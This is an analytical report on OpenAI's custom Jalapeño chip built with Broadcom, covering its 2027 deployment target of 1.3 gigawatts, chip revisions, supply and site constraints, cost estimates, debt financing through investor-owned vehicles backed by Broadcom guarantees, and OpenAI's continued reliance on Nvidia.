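As of December 5, 2026, the project was on schedule only in the sense that it had not yet missed a date, and the hardest dates were still to come. Neither Broadcom nor OpenAI had announced a delay, and the target for 2027 had risen from over one gigawatt to 1.3 gigawatts. But the chips Broadcom shipped in the summer were almost certainly early versions for testing, and there was no public report of Jalapeño being used to answer users' requests. OpenAI was also still negotiating for a building that would house nearly a quarter of the 2027 capacity.

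### From a forecast to a commitment

On June 3, 2026, three months after his first forecast, Tan told investors that Broadcom had delivered silicon to OpenAI and was on track for production in late 2026. He also said there was "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The commitment was part of the agreement to reach ten gigawatts by 2029.

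A contract is firmer than the "committed element" Tan had mentioned in December 2025, but he did not say whether it requires Broadcom to deliver the chips, OpenAI to buy them, or both, and he mentioned no penalty for missing the date. Broadcom cannot deploy a gigawatt by itself. On the same call, Tan and his outgoing finance chief, Kirsten Spears, insisted that the company sells only chips, not racks. Tan also said Broadcom had received Meta's order for its first gigawatt, but for OpenAI he mentioned only the commitment.

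OpenAI has made public promises only about the start of deployment. In June it said the first Jalapeño systems would go into service by the end of 2026, and it repeated this in August. A few racks in one data center would fulfill that promise.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | State of the chip | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Tan | Not specified | Over 1 gigawatt in 2027 |
| June 3 | Tan | Silicon delivered | Production in late 2026; 1.3 gigawatts in 2027; 10 by 2029 |
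| June 24 | OpenAI | Engineering samples running in the lab | First deployment by the end of 2026 |
| August 25 | OpenAI | Production qualification under way | First deployment by the end of 2026 |
| September 2 | Tan | Shipped in the quarter ended August 2 | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027; over 5 in 2028 |

These dates have held since June, and the end of 2026 is still just within the window the companies set in October 2025. The chip itself also arrived on time. OpenAI had silicon by June 3, between six and seven months after the design went to TSMC, close to the six months Reuters described as typical.

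### What Broadcom shipped in the summer

On September 2, Tan said Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that had just ended. Eight days earlier, Shan and colleagues had written that it would "still be some time" before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples. Both statements are true if Broadcom shipped engineering samples.

Tan's wording supports this reading. He said Broadcom had delivered Google's Ironwood TPU "in high volume" and begun "production shipments" of its successor, and he expected "production shipments" of Meta's chip in the following quarter. He said only that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño and would continue to ship it. He had every reason to announce the start of Jalapeño's production if it had happened, and in June he had said it would begin in late 2026. CRN wrote that Broadcom had "started shipping" Jalapeño right after describing production shipments of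 Google's chip, so readers could easily have thought the two chips were equally far along.

The chip's revision is better evidence than the wording. TSMC was still manufacturing B0, the improved version, in late August, so any Jalapeño chips that Broadcom shipped by August 2 must have been the first version, A0. OpenAI published B0's arithmetic speed as the chip's specification, so it presumably wants to deploy B0 in volume. If so, OpenAI had none of the chips it wants to deploy in volume when the quarter ended.

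The summer shipments do not count as progress toward 1.3 gigawatts, but they were useful. OpenAI needed working chips to write software and test racks, and it could do much of that work on A0 while TSMC made B0.

### Shipped, installed and serving users

After Broadcom ships a production chip, Celestica still has to build it into a rack and a data center operator has to install the rack. OpenAI can then load a model, check its answers and start sending it users' requests. Broadcom gets its revenue near the start of this process, so in a given month it can report sales of chips that are not yet doing useful work for OpenAI.

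Tan acknowledged this gap in September, when Morgan Stanley analyst Joseph Moore asked what limited Broadcom's forecast. Tan said that Broadcom could ship significantly more, but that he sometimes wondered whether customers would deploy the chips "on a timely basis". Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein then added up the plans Tan had described and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan accepted the 30-gigawatt total but did not expect all of it to be running within those two years, because the buildings have to be ready first. He based his revenue forecast on "somewhat less".

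Tan said Jalapeño was "on track for the planned deployment of 1.3 gigawatts", but those 1.3 gigawatts are part of the 30 that he expected to fall partly behind schedule, and he did not say which customers he thought would be late. Broadcom could meet its revenue forecast in a year when OpenAI misses its target.

Tan's forecast may allow for a lot of slippage. Later in the call, he put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the $115 billion forecast for 2027 would cover only about four to six of the ten gigawatts. But he had also seemed to accept Rasgon's estimate of $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with all ten, so it is unclear from his figures how much slippage he expected.

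It is also unclear whether "2027" means the calendar year or Broadcom's fiscal year, which ends in October. Tan told Rasgon that "we're talking about fiscal years". If so, OpenAI has two months less than most news reports imply, although anything it installs in November and December 2026 counts. The contract may instead use calendar years, like the ten-gigawatt agreement, which has a deadline at the end of 2029.

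A two-month delay could matter because deployment is likely to speed up during the year. In June, Tan agreed with Rasgon that Broadcom's 2027 shipments to all customers would be weighted toward the second half. If OpenAI follows the same pattern and installs, say, 70 percent of its 1.3 gigawatts in the last six months, it would add about 150 megawatts a month then, and a two-month delay would leave it about 300 megawatts short.

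### A building near Austin

On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported that OpenAI was discussing leasing a data center from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, to house about 300 megawatts of Jalapeño chips. The site is near Austin, Texas, and has a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, with one building of about 300 megawatts and another of about 450, according to Faisal's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) relayed the report the next day. The report relied on unnamed sources, Reuters could not immediately verify it, and the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

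If the report is right, OpenAI is looking for space on the necessary scale, since 300 megawatts is 23 percent of the 2027 target. But it is looking rather late, because it had not yet agreed a lease in December 2026 and Faisal describes the buildings as planned. Unless construction is already well advanced, they can contribute only toward the end of 2027. Cooling may also use some of the 300 megawatts, leaving less for the racks.

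The other gigawatt has to be installed elsewhere. Tan said in OpenAI's June announcement that deployment with Microsoft and other partners would begin in 2026, but the announcement gave no figure for any of them. Faisal writes that the Texas building would be the chip's first large-scale site. If so, any installation at Microsoft in 2026 would be small, which is consistent with the promise of "initial deployment."

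In August, OpenAI also leased a much larger site, a ten-gigawatt campus, from the same landlord, SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). A campus of that size normally takes years to build, so it probably matters more for Jalapeño's successors than for the 2027 target.

OpenAI also changed who runs its compute and data center units. In October, Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, took over from Sachin Katti, who stayed on as an adviser, according to *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* (Constantin, 2026). Changing the head of data centers two months before a first deployment could slow some decisions, but it is not evidence that Jalapeño was late.

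Broadcom reports its next results on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026). The results cover a quarter that ended around the start of November, before the promised deployment, although Tan can comment on what has happened since. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's new finance chief, said in September that the company did not intend to update its 2027 and 2028 AI revenue forecasts every quarter, so unchanged forecasts on December 9 would be weak evidence about OpenAI's schedule.

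### Wafers, substrates and memory

Tan has given conflicting accounts of Broadcom's supply for 2028. In March he said the company had secured it. In June he said Broadcom had secured what it needed for 2026 and 2027 and was "working on 2028 and 2029 right now". In September he again said it had secured enough for 2028.

Broadcom's plans for 2028 probably outgrew the supply it had arranged. Tan said in June that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted far more capacity than Broadcom had expected six months earlier. By September he was forecasting $230 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2028, twice the figure for 2027. This explanation is more likely than Broadcom losing its suppliers in the spring and winning them back in the summer.

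"Secured" also means enough supply for Broadcom's own forecast, and Tan said demand was higher than that. OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts are only about 13 percent of what Broadcom's customers plan for 2027, so Broadcom could still deliver them in a general shortage. But Tan did not say which customers Broadcom would supply first, and Anthropic's orders are nearly four times as large as OpenAI's.

Tan said Broadcom had to match its supplies of leading-edge wafers, substrates and high-bandwidth memory to its forecast. Substrates are so scarce that Broadcom is building a substrate factory in Singapore with a partner. It expects to start using the factory in fiscal 2027, which Tan said would address "a key part of our supply bottlenecks". New factories often take time to reach good yields, and this one is due to start up in the same year as Jalapeño's volume deployment. It is unclear whether Jalapeño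 will depend on it. Blayne Curtis, an analyst at Jefferies, asked whether any custom accelerators would use the Singapore capacity and also raised interposers, the bases that hold the processor and memory together in packaging like Jalapeño's, but Tan answered only about the substrates.

The chip's high-bandwidth memory, HBM4, is a risk to the schedule because Samsung is probably the main supplier and Nvidia's Rubin also uses HBM4. If Samsung has trouble making it, OpenAI may not be able to switch suppliers quickly, since another company's memory would have to be tested with the chip first.

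Ordinary memory could also cause a delay. CRN reported that Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, a statement Tan made only about system memory. Server processors use this memory, and customers generally have to find it themselves. Each rack of Jalapeño chips works with a second rack of those processors, so a shortage of common memory chips could leave finished accelerators unused.

### A revised chip and unfinished software

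OpenAI says it was still carrying out production qualification in late August. In this stage engineers run sample chips for long periods, often at high temperatures and at the limits of their voltage range, to find faults that a short test would miss. They have to repeat at least some of this for B0, because a revision can introduce new faults.

If B0 had a serious fault, TSMC would have to make another revision. That could take about six months if the transistors had to change, and less if engineers could fix the fault by changing only the wiring. A factory can keep partly finished wafers in reserve and add the new wiring to them. A six-month delay from early 2027 would push most of that year's deployment into the fourth quarter or 2028.

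OpenAI has a fallback in A0, which already runs large models at competitive speeds. Shan and colleagues expect B0 to do 25 percent more work per watt, so A0 would do a fifth less work than planned with the same electricity. If A0 is reliable enough for production, a problem with B0 would be more likely to reduce the efficiency of the 2027 deployment than to delay it.

The software has further to go. In August, OpenAI was still testing more models and preparing to operate the chip at scale. The laboratory runs that Shan and colleagues described used at most 32 chips, whereas a full pod has 2,048. Hardware failures are much more frequent at that size. If each chip failed once every five years on average, 32 chips would have a failure about every two months, and a pod would have more than one a day. The software has to detect each failure and move the work to other chips without losing users'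 conversations.

Immature software is unlikely to stop the first deployment, because OpenAI can start with small models or a small share of its traffic while it fixes the software. But it could leave installed racks underused for months. That delay would not appear in Broadcom's shipments, and it might not appear in a count of installed gigawatts.

### Land, power and shells

In September, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked Tan whether data center sites were the largest constraint for fiscal 2027. Tan did not rank the constraints, but said that land, power and shells (data center buildings before the computing equipment goes in) were "more than a big concern" because they determine when capacity becomes available. He told another analyst that Broadcom checks how much of each a customer has before it accepts the customer's demand as real and includes it in its forecast.

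The same problem is why customers order so early. Broadcom booked more than $30 billion in AI orders in its spring quarter but shipped only $10.8 billion. Tan said in June that the gap came from customers reserving chips while they arranged power and buildings, not from a shortage of Broadcom's components. Some of the delivery dates were only what customers hoped for.

OpenAI has less control over its sites than Google or Meta because it depends more on other companies' data centers. Vivek Arya of Bank of America pointed out that a cloud provider may have its own preference for which chips to install. Tan conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on cloud providers in the short term, but expected both to run their own data centers eventually. Paying for the capacity is another risk, and Broadcom is helping to arrange the financing.

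Of these constraints, sites look most likely to make OpenAI miss the 2027 target. The chip works, Broadcom says it has the supplies, and OpenAI can improve the software while the racks are running, but it has no similar way to work around a missing grid connection. The talks in Texas suggest that OpenAI was still filling gaps in its plan a month before 2027 began.

### The next two generations

Tan said in September that a second OpenAI chip was approaching tape-out and a third was in development. OpenAI had described the two chips more cautiously a week earlier, as "deep in development" and "taking shape".

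The second chip is unlikely to help with the 2027 target, so essentially all of the 1.3 gigawatts will have to be Jalapeño. Jalapeño taped out in November 2025, and OpenAI plans to first deploy it about 13 months later, with volume deployment the following year. If the second chip taped out at the end of 2026 and took just as long, it would enter service around the start of 2028. OpenAI could move faster with the second chip because it now has software, racks and test equipment to build on.

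For 2028, Tan said he had "line of sight" to more than five gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor combined, which would make OpenAI Broadcom's second-largest custom chip customer after Anthropic. That is a weaker claim than the contractual commitment he cited for 2027. It suggests that Broadcom knows of the demand and sees a way to supply it, but OpenAI may not have ordered the chips.

Five gigawatts is nearly four times the 2027 target. To install it evenly over the year, OpenAI would have to add about 420 megawatts a month, or the entire 2027 target roughly every three months. A delay in 2027 would make this harder, because the late racks would need the same buildings and installation crews as the new ones.

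Ten gigawatts by the end of 2029 then leaves at most 3.7 for the final year:

10 − 1.3 − 5 = 3.7 gigawatts

The small number of racks due in 2026 would slightly reduce the remaining capacity. Deploying more than five gigawatts in 2028 would reduce it further. If OpenAI deployed six that year, 2.7 gigawatts would remain.

Installing less in 2029 than in 2028 would be strange for a company that expects demand to keep growing. OpenAI may now see the ten gigawatts as a minimum that it expects to exceed, which would fit Tan's remark that demand had run far ahead of expectations. Or the 2028 figure may be ambitious, with the final year giving the companies room to catch up. If OpenAI met only half of its targets for 2027 and 2028, it would have 3.15 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and would need another 6.85 in 2029 to reach ten.

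## How many chips is that, what do they cost and who pays?

The 1.3 gigawatts planned for 2027 come to roughly a million Jalapeño chips. The only published price for that order is about $18 billion, although other figures for Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt would put it between $14 billion and $39 billion. OpenAI may never own most of the chips, because Broadcom has been looking for investors to buy them and lease them to OpenAI. Broadcom had already made two such arrangements for Anthropic by the end of October 2026, but as of December 5 there was no public report that it had closed one for OpenAI.

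### About a million chips

Neither company has published the number of chips, so any count is an estimate based on power. At Jalapeño's 700-watt rating, 1.3 gigawatts would run almost 1.9 million chips if nothing else in the building used electricity. If the host processors, network and cooling bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the same power would run 0.9 to 1.3 million.

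The figure of 160 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues give for a rack of 128 chips and its host rack narrows the range:

1.3 GW ÷ 160 kW ≈ 8,100 pairs of racks

8,100 × 128 ≈ 1.04 million chips

This assumes that Tan's gigawatts cover only the racks. If they also cover the building, and cooling and other losses add 20 percent, the count falls to about 870,000. But each chip drew at most 550 watts in OpenAI's tests. At that level the same supply would run nearly 1.2 million chips, although the faster revised version may need more power.

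A million is ten times the 100,000 chips that Tan gave in March as an example of a quantity few companies can produce quickly.

### Three prices for a gigawatt

On Broadcom's September call, Stacy Rasgon divided the company's AI revenue forecasts by the capacity its customers planned and got $11 billion to $12 billion in revenue per gigawatt. Tan put the figure at $20 billion to $30 billion. He expected his figure to stay stable from one generation to the next, because newer chips cost more but also use more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt.

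Another figure, $18 billion, is for OpenAI's order alone. It comes from *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*, Gardizy's May 2026 report in The Information on negotiations over the project's first phase. That phase covers 1.3 gigawatts, according to Stocktwits' *AVGO Stock Drops After Financing Deal With OpenAI For Custom Chips Hits Snag*, so the figure works out at about $14 billion per gigawatt.

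The table applies each price to the 2027 plan, assuming 1.04 million chips. The price per chip includes a share of the network switches.

| Basis | Per gigawatt | For 1.3 gigawatts | Per chip | Share of Broadcom's $115 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasgon's calculation | $11–12 billion | $14–16 billion | $14,000–15,000 | 12–14% |
| Gardizy's report | $14 billion | $18 billion | $17,000 | 16% |
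| Tan's range | $20–30 billion | $26–39 billion | $25,000–38,000 | 23–34% |

Rasgon's figure is an average over six customers and depends on two totals that do not quite match. The revenue total includes Broadcom's sales of network switches to companies with no custom accelerators, which makes the figure too high. The gigawatt total includes some capacity that Tan did not expect customers to have running in time, which makes it too low. If many projects are delayed, the second error is much larger and could explain most of the gap between Rasgon's figure and Tan's.

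Gardizy's $18 billion figure is the best guide to what OpenAI expected to pay in the spring, because it is about this chip and draws on an internal memo. The price may have risen since then; by September, analysts were asking Broadcom about the rising cost of memory.

The last column is also based on Broadcom shipping the whole order within its fiscal 2027. Even at Tan's highest price, two-thirds of Broadcom's AI revenue that year would come from other customers.

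### Is it half the cost of a GPU?

Tan told investors that Jalapeño could run leading models "at half the cost of a GPU". CRN repeated the claim without saying what it was half of. When Rasgon said that a competitor had suggested about $40 billion per gigawatt, Tan replied that custom chips cost less than half as much.

Tan cannot sensibly have been comparing the prices of single chips. A Jalapeño uses about a third as much power as a Rubin GPU, so if the two do similar amounts of work per watt, a buyer would be paying half the price of a Rubin for about a third of the work.

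The claim looks better per gigawatt. The middle of Rasgon's range, $11.5 billion, is 29 percent of $40 billion. But the $20 billion to $30 billion that Tan himself gave a few minutes later is 50 to 75 percent of $40 billion, so by his figures a customer would save at most half.

The two amounts also cover different equipment. Rasgon did not name the competitor, but it was almost certainly Nvidia, whose $40 billion probably includes the server processors, GPUs and most of the network, all of which it sells. Broadcom's revenue excludes the host processors, their memory, and Celestica's work on the boards and racks, all of which OpenAI or its partners must pay for separately. A fair comparison would add those costs to Broadcom's amount, but nobody has published them.

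Neither figure includes the building, its cooling or its grid connection, which cost about the same whichever chips are used. If those cost $20 billion per gigawatt, replacing $40 billion of Nvidia equipment with $20 billion to $30 billion of Broadcom's would cut the total from $60 billion to $40 billion to $50 billion, a saving of a sixth to a third. The extra host equipment would reduce that saving.

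OpenAI ultimately cares about the cost of each token, and the outside evidence does not yet support Tan on that. Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño ahead of Vera Rubin per megawatt but only about level with it per dollar. If both ratings are for the same speed per user, they must have put the cost of a megawatt of Jalapeño at least as high as that of a megawatt of Rubin. However, only Rubin was using speculative decoding, and adding it to Jalapeño could bring Jalapeño's cost per token to well under half of Rubin's. Tan may turn out to be right about some workloads, but the results published by September did not show that.

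Reuters' sources had estimated that designing a chip of this kind would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Spread over a million chips, that adds only $500 to $1,000 to each chip's $17,000 price. Over 100,000 chips, it would add $5,000 to $10,000 each, enough to wipe out much of the saving. OpenAI therefore needs the large deployment to make the chip cheap, as well as to get more computing power.

### Would Microsoft buy 40 percent?

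In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom presented their partnership as settled, but the following spring they were still negotiating how to pay for it, Gardizy writes. Broadcom would finance the first phase only if Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40 percent of the chips, an OpenAI executive told colleagues in an April memo. Microsoft would install the chips in its own data centers and rent them back to OpenAI, according to Newsquawk's *OpenAI’s AI chip deal with Broadcom (AVGO) hits USD 18bln financing snag*.

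Forty percent of the first phase is 520 megawatts, or about 415,000 chips costing roughly $7 billion. A person involved in the talks told The Information that a commitment from Microsoft would make Broadcom confident of getting its money back. Microsoft has excellent credit and decades of experience with data centers. It also sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, so it could have used the chips even if OpenAI stopped renting them.

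Sachin Katti, who then ran OpenAI's computing operation, called the dependence on Microsoft "financially unattractive" and a long-term drag in an internal message, according to The Decoder's *Broadcom reportedly won't build OpenAI's custom chip unless Microsoft buys 40 percent*. A company that buys chips and rents them out expects a profit, which would reduce OpenAI's saving from designing the chip. Katti still wanted to go ahead for strategic reasons and noted that the arrangement would apply only to the first chip.

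The Decoder's headline overstates the problem. Broadcom's condition applied only to its own financial support, and OpenAI could in principle have found the money elsewhere. Investors still took the report seriously, and Broadcom's shares fell 3 percent that day.

Microsoft had not agreed when the story appeared, and neither company has since said whether it did. OpenAI's June announcement establishes only that Microsoft will host some of the chips. Microsoft could own those chips, as Broadcom wanted, or just provide space and power for racks that someone else owns.

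### Chips that investors own

On June 9, a few weeks after the report about Microsoft, Broadcom announced another way to pay, the AI XPV Platform, which it had set up with Apollo and Blackstone. These two American firms invest money for insurers, pension funds and other institutions. Apollo (2026) said the goal was more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028, using Broadcom's chips, for AI developers "including Anthropic and OpenAI".

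The two labs plan to install about that much. Tan's September figures come to 16 gigawatts for Anthropic from 2026 to 2028 and 6.3 for OpenAI, or 22.3 in all. The platform does not already have the money for 20 gigawatts. Each project needs its own financing deal, or tranche. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said in September that the labs would look for financing from many sources, with Broadcom helping only in some cases. The first tranche raised $35 billion for slightly more than one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost nearly $700 billion.

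The deals depend on a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own certain assets and owe the debt against them. As The Next Web's *Broadcom seeks more than $60bn in debt to fund AI chips* explains, the debt stays off the balance sheet of the company that set up the vehicle, and the vehicle's investors have a claim on the assets inside it. In the first tranche, Apollo's Atlas SP unit created the vehicle, which borrowed most of the money and raised the rest from shareholders. The vehicle then bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the lenders.

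So Broadcom gets paid for its chips near the start, and the lab spreads the cost over several years. If the lab's products do well, it pays the rent out of the revenue the chips help earn.

The lenders accepted different amounts of risk. The A1 notes paid 1 percentage point more than US government debt, and the A2 notes paid 5.75 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Broadcom guaranteed both, but not the remaining $4.5 billion of B notes, which paid 8.5 percent. The B notes also rank behind the others for repayment, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference in interest. Still, borrowing $10 billion at 5.75 percent instead of 8.5 saves the vehicle $275 million a year, and it can pass some of that on to the lab as lower rent.

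### What Broadcom guarantees

Broadcom's promise is called residual value support, or a residual value guarantee. Residual value is what used equipment will sell for when a lease ends or the tenant stops paying. Lenders worry about it because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. If Anthropic stopped paying rent and the sale of its chips did not raise enough, Broadcom would have to pay holders of the A1 and A2 notes everything they were still owed.

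Broadcom disclosed the size of this promise in its filing for the quarter that ended in May. It had agreed to back the customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. The exposure grows as racks go into service and shrinks as the customer pays rent. If the customer defaults, Broadcom could reduce its loss by selling the racks, or by taking over the lease and looking for another user.

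In September Thuener called such guarantees "modest" and low-risk. The risk may be low, but $29 billion is 83 percent of a $35 billion deal. If the guaranteed notes total $29 billion and the B notes $4.5 billion, shareholders put in only about $1.5 billion. Their money would then absorb very little of the loss in a default, and the safety of most of the debt would depend on Broadcom's credit.

No terms for OpenAI are public, but an invented example with the same structure shows who would lose money if it stopped paying. Suppose a vehicle buys $18 billion worth of Jalapeño systems with $15 billion of guaranteed debt, $2 billion of unguaranteed debt and $1 billion from shareholders. After two years OpenAI stops paying rent, with $10 billion of the guaranteed debt outstanding. The vehicle sells the racks for $3 billion, which goes to the guaranteed lenders, and Broadcom pays them the other $7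 billion. The unguaranteed lenders lose whatever they are still owed, and the shareholders' stake is worthless. The guaranteed lenders would lose money only if Broadcom could not pay either.

The sale price is the weak point in this example, more so for Jalapeño than for Anthropic's TPUs. Google uses TPUs at enormous scale and could take some over, whereas OpenAI is Jalapeño's only user. The chip runs other developers' models, but to run them fast a buyer would need OpenAI's software and engineers who understood it. OpenAI would also be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak, which is when other companies would least want used accelerators. A guarantee on Jalapeño is therefore riskier for Broadcom than the same guarantee on a TPU, which may be why Broadcom wanted Microsoft to buy so many of the chips.

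### Thirty billion dollars for OpenAI

The platform's second large deal was also for Anthropic. On October 26 Blackstone and three banks lined up $63 billion to buy Broadcom's accelerators and network equipment, with deliveries starting in 2027, according to *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story on KSL. About $43.5 billion was senior debt, which the vehicle must repay first, and Broadcom again supported the residual value.

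OpenAI was at a much earlier stage. 龙's *博通拟为OpenAI筹集300亿美元债务融资，AI算力扩张加速转向杠杆化* relayed a Bloomberg report of October 8 that Broadcom had held preliminary talks about raising roughly $30 billion of debt for OpenAI's chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said no formal process had begun and the plans could change. Broadcom, OpenAI and Blackstone declined to comment.

Thirty billion dollars is much more than the $18 billion that Gardizy reported in May. The new package may include some chips for 2028, or pay for complete racks and host processors as well as Broadcom's parts. Anthropic's first deal, for racks, cost up to $35 billion per gigawatt, so $30 billion for 1.3 gigawatts of complete systems would be plausible. The price of the chips may also have risen. If Microsoft had bought 40 percent of the first phase, the remaining chips would have cost only about $11 billion at the May price, and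 $30 billion of debt would be even harder to explain without chips for later years. The size of the package therefore suggests that OpenAI was not counting on Microsoft to pay for many of the chips.

If OpenAI repaid the full amount over five years, as in Anthropic's lease, at 6.5 percent interest, its rent would be about $4.3 billion a year on $18 billion, or $7.2 billion a year on $30 billion. Electricity would add much less, about $800 million a year for 1.3 gigawatts running continuously at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour.

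OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $50 billion a year at the end of September, the Financial Times reported, so this rent would take 9 to 14 percent of it. But Brady (2026), in *The AI race may be decided by financing—not just better chips*, points out that this revenue figure is about $20 billion lower than the one circulating among investors a month earlier. Brady adds that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate revenue differently. A lender would want to know which figure is right before deciding whether OpenAI can pay rent until 2032.

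Tan was much more optimistic. He told investors that each gigawatt could bring a lab $30 billion in annual revenue, or $39 billion for OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts. OpenAI could then easily pay the rent. Even on $30 billion of debt, rent and electricity together come to about $6 billion a year per gigawatt, a fifth of the revenue Tan projected. But $39 billion would increase OpenAI's revenue by almost 80 percent, and more chips alone do not bring in customers. OpenAI also has to pay for its buildings, staff and training out of the same revenue.

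### Is Broadcom paying for its own demand?

In vendor financing, a seller helps its customers borrow the money to buy its products. The practice is common and often harmless, and Brady notes that General Motors and General Electric did it for decades. But sales can look healthy while the seller takes on the risk that customers will not pay, and the losses may appear only years after the revenue.

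In The Information in June, Campbell and Pau called the first Anthropic deal a risky move by Broadcom to boost demand for its chips. Nvidia uses similar methods, but they considered this a bigger gamble for Broadcom because it has less money to fall back on. Broadcom had not mentioned its guarantee when it announced the platform.

Broadcom had $24 billion in cash at the start of August and almost $60 billion of its own debt. It was generating $13.7 billion in free cash flow a quarter, so it could cover the $29 billion guarantee in a little over two quarters if nothing else went wrong. If its support for the second deal covers all of the $43.5 billion in senior debt, its maximum exposure to Anthropic alone could reach $72.5 billion, although the two guarantees may not peak at the same time. A deal for OpenAI on similar terms would add more than $20 billion. The credit rating agency Moody's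 described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that the risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short period.

These risks are also connected. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, so one might fail because the other is winning. Broadcom would then still have a healthy customer, which might take over some of the equipment. But if businesses spent less on AI, both could have trouble paying at once, and Broadcom would face claims on its guarantees as its new orders fell.

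Broadcom says the demand already exists and that OpenAI and Anthropic only lack the cash. Tan compared them to "two geniuses in the middle of Outer Mongolia" who need help to get to college, and called helping them "a great investment". His other four customers can pay for their own chips. Thuener added that Broadcom does not lend directly and that outside investors "independently underwrite" the deals, meaning they judge the risk themselves and put up the money.

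Tan has a point about demand, since Broadcom's customers want more chips than it can supply and hundreds of millions of people use the labs' products. Broadcom is not like a manufacturer that lends money to get rid of unwanted stock. But a lab will take more chips when Broadcom guarantees the debt, so its orders under a guarantee don't show how many it would order without one.

Thuener's argument about independent investors is weaker, because buyers of the guaranteed notes can rely on Broadcom and do not need to think hard about Anthropic. Only the shareholders and the buyers of the B notes had to judge Anthropic itself, and the B notes made up an eighth of the first deal.

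A better defense, which neither of them made on the call, is that Broadcom earns a large profit on what it sells. Its chip business had a gross margin of about 67 percent in the summer quarter, so the average chip costs roughly a third of its selling price to make. Accelerators earn less than average, but even at a 50 percent margin, Broadcom would make $9 billion in gross profit on an $18 billion sale to OpenAI, more than it would have to pay out in the $7 billion example above. Broadcom could still profit from a deal that went badly for everyone else, provided it had not already spent the money on dividends and new factories.

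Investors became more nervous about AI in the autumn. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). In late November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it was now more likely to spread, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank was describing the whole industry, but "circular" clearly fits a chip supplier that guarantees the debt its customers use to buy its chips.

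Falling share prices do not change the leases Anthropic has already signed. OpenAI is more exposed because its package was still under discussion when prices fell most. Tan had also said in September that Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing would change its credit, while Broadcom had "less clarity" about OpenAI. If lenders now ask for better terms, OpenAI could pay more interest, Broadcom could guarantee a larger share, or the two could go back to Microsoft.

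## How far does the chip reduce OpenAI's reliance on Nvidia?

Jalapeño should lower Nvidia's share of OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI does not plan to buy less from Nvidia. Nvidia said on August 17, 2026 that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030, about nine times the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño due in 2027. If Broadcom's forecasts hold, OpenAI's own chips might make up a tenth to a fifth of its capacity at the end of 2027 and a third to two-fifths a year later. OpenAI would still need Nvidia for training and would also depend on Broadcom.

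### From a letter of intent to a lease in Ohio

Until Jalapeño enters service, OpenAI runs on other companies' chips, mainly Nvidia's. *OpenAI’s $122B push for AI infrastructure* lists Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google among the cloud companies that provide OpenAI's computing capacity.

OpenAI's largest arrangement with Nvidia began as a letter of intent. NVIDIA (2025) announced on September 22, 2025, that OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, starting with one gigawatt of Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt went into service.

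The companies never signed a contract for that investment. Ten weeks later Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told an investor conference that they still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Huang said the $100 billion was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026). Nvidia took a $30 billion stake in OpenAI instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

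The hardware plans went ahead despite the smaller investment. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for about eight gigawatts at PORTS-Pike, a campus that SB Energy is developing at a former uranium enrichment plant in Ohio. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and will pay only as capacity becomes available. The eight gigawatts cover only computing equipment, and NVIDIA (2026) says the campus will be supported by at least ten gigawatts of new power generation. OpenAI says the campus will host only Nvidia's hardware, so Jalapeño's successors will need other sites.

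OpenAI's own chips might still be used in the second half of the Ohio project. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia has exclusivity over only the first 4.25 gigawatts and an option on the other 3.75. Nvidia also leaves those 3.75 gigawatts out of its total of 12 gigawatts, which would rise to about 16 if it used the option. Its claim on the second half therefore looks less settled than OpenAI's announcement suggests.

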